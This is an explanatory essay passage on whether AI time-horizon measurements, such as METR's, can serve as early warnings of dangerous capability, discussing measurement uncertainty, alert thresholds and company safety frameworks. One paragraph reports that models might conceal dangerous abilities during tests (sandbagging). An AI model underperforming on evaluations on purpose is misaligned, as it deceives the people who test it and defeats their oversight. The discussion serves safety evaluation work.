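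In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for success. That jump did not happen, although horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days.

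The horizon of any one model is very uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans about a year of progress. An alarm set at a horizon of eight hours might therefore go off many months early or late, even if the trend were perfectly regular.

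The pace of the trend is easier to estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could still be affected if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possibility that has not been tested.

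*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely, so a regular past trend is not enough to predict future progress. The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of measured progress could partly reflect models moving through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

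Time-horizon estimates also become less reliable as models solve most of the available tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on older models. This is a problem for a warning system because the measurements are least certain for the newest and most capable models.

It is also unclear how far the trend applies to other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

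Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Someone who used the benchmark to forecast when AI could take over long research projects might therefore warn far too early. The gap does not show that METR's measurements are wrong, because the companies measured different and messier tasks.

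### Alerts set below the danger level

Developers can use measurements like these as a warning by setting an alert threshold below the level they consider dangerous. When a model reaches that threshold, they study it more closely or strengthen protections before a later model becomes dangerous. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the danger level.

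The right gap between the alert level and the dangerous level depends on how fast the ability is growing. Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and needs six months to prepare. If horizons double every seven months, an alert at 22 hours gives enough time. If they double every 3.6 months, the same alert gives only about three months, and the developer would need to set it at about 13 hours. Time between tests reduces the notice further, and a single new model could go from below the alert level to above the dangerous one.

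Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. They scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition it is hard to judge whether a margin is wide enough. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which matters because an alert threshold can only cover an ability that someone has listed and built a test for. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

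Models might also conceal dangerous abilities during tests, which Stelling and colleagues call sandbagging. This would produce a kind of false negative that ecologists don't face, because ecosystems cannot recognise when someone is testing them.

These alerts are hard to score as forecasts because, if a developer strengthens its protections after an alert and no harm follows, the alert may have been either a success or a false alarm. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that, more generally, too few AI forecasts have known outcomes to judge how reliable the forecasting methods are. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time and building systems that can detect sudden breaks in trends as well as extend them.

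A recent estimate of the pace of AI progress shows how uncertain such an alarm can be. METR estimated in November 2026 that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

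Forethought proposed treating a doubling of the pace as a warning and a tripling as very dangerous. These limits use an earlier baseline than METR's estimate and count only software progress, so the two are not directly comparable. If a developer applied the limits to METR's estimate anyway, the central figure would trigger the warning, but the interval would range from well below the warning level to the danger level.
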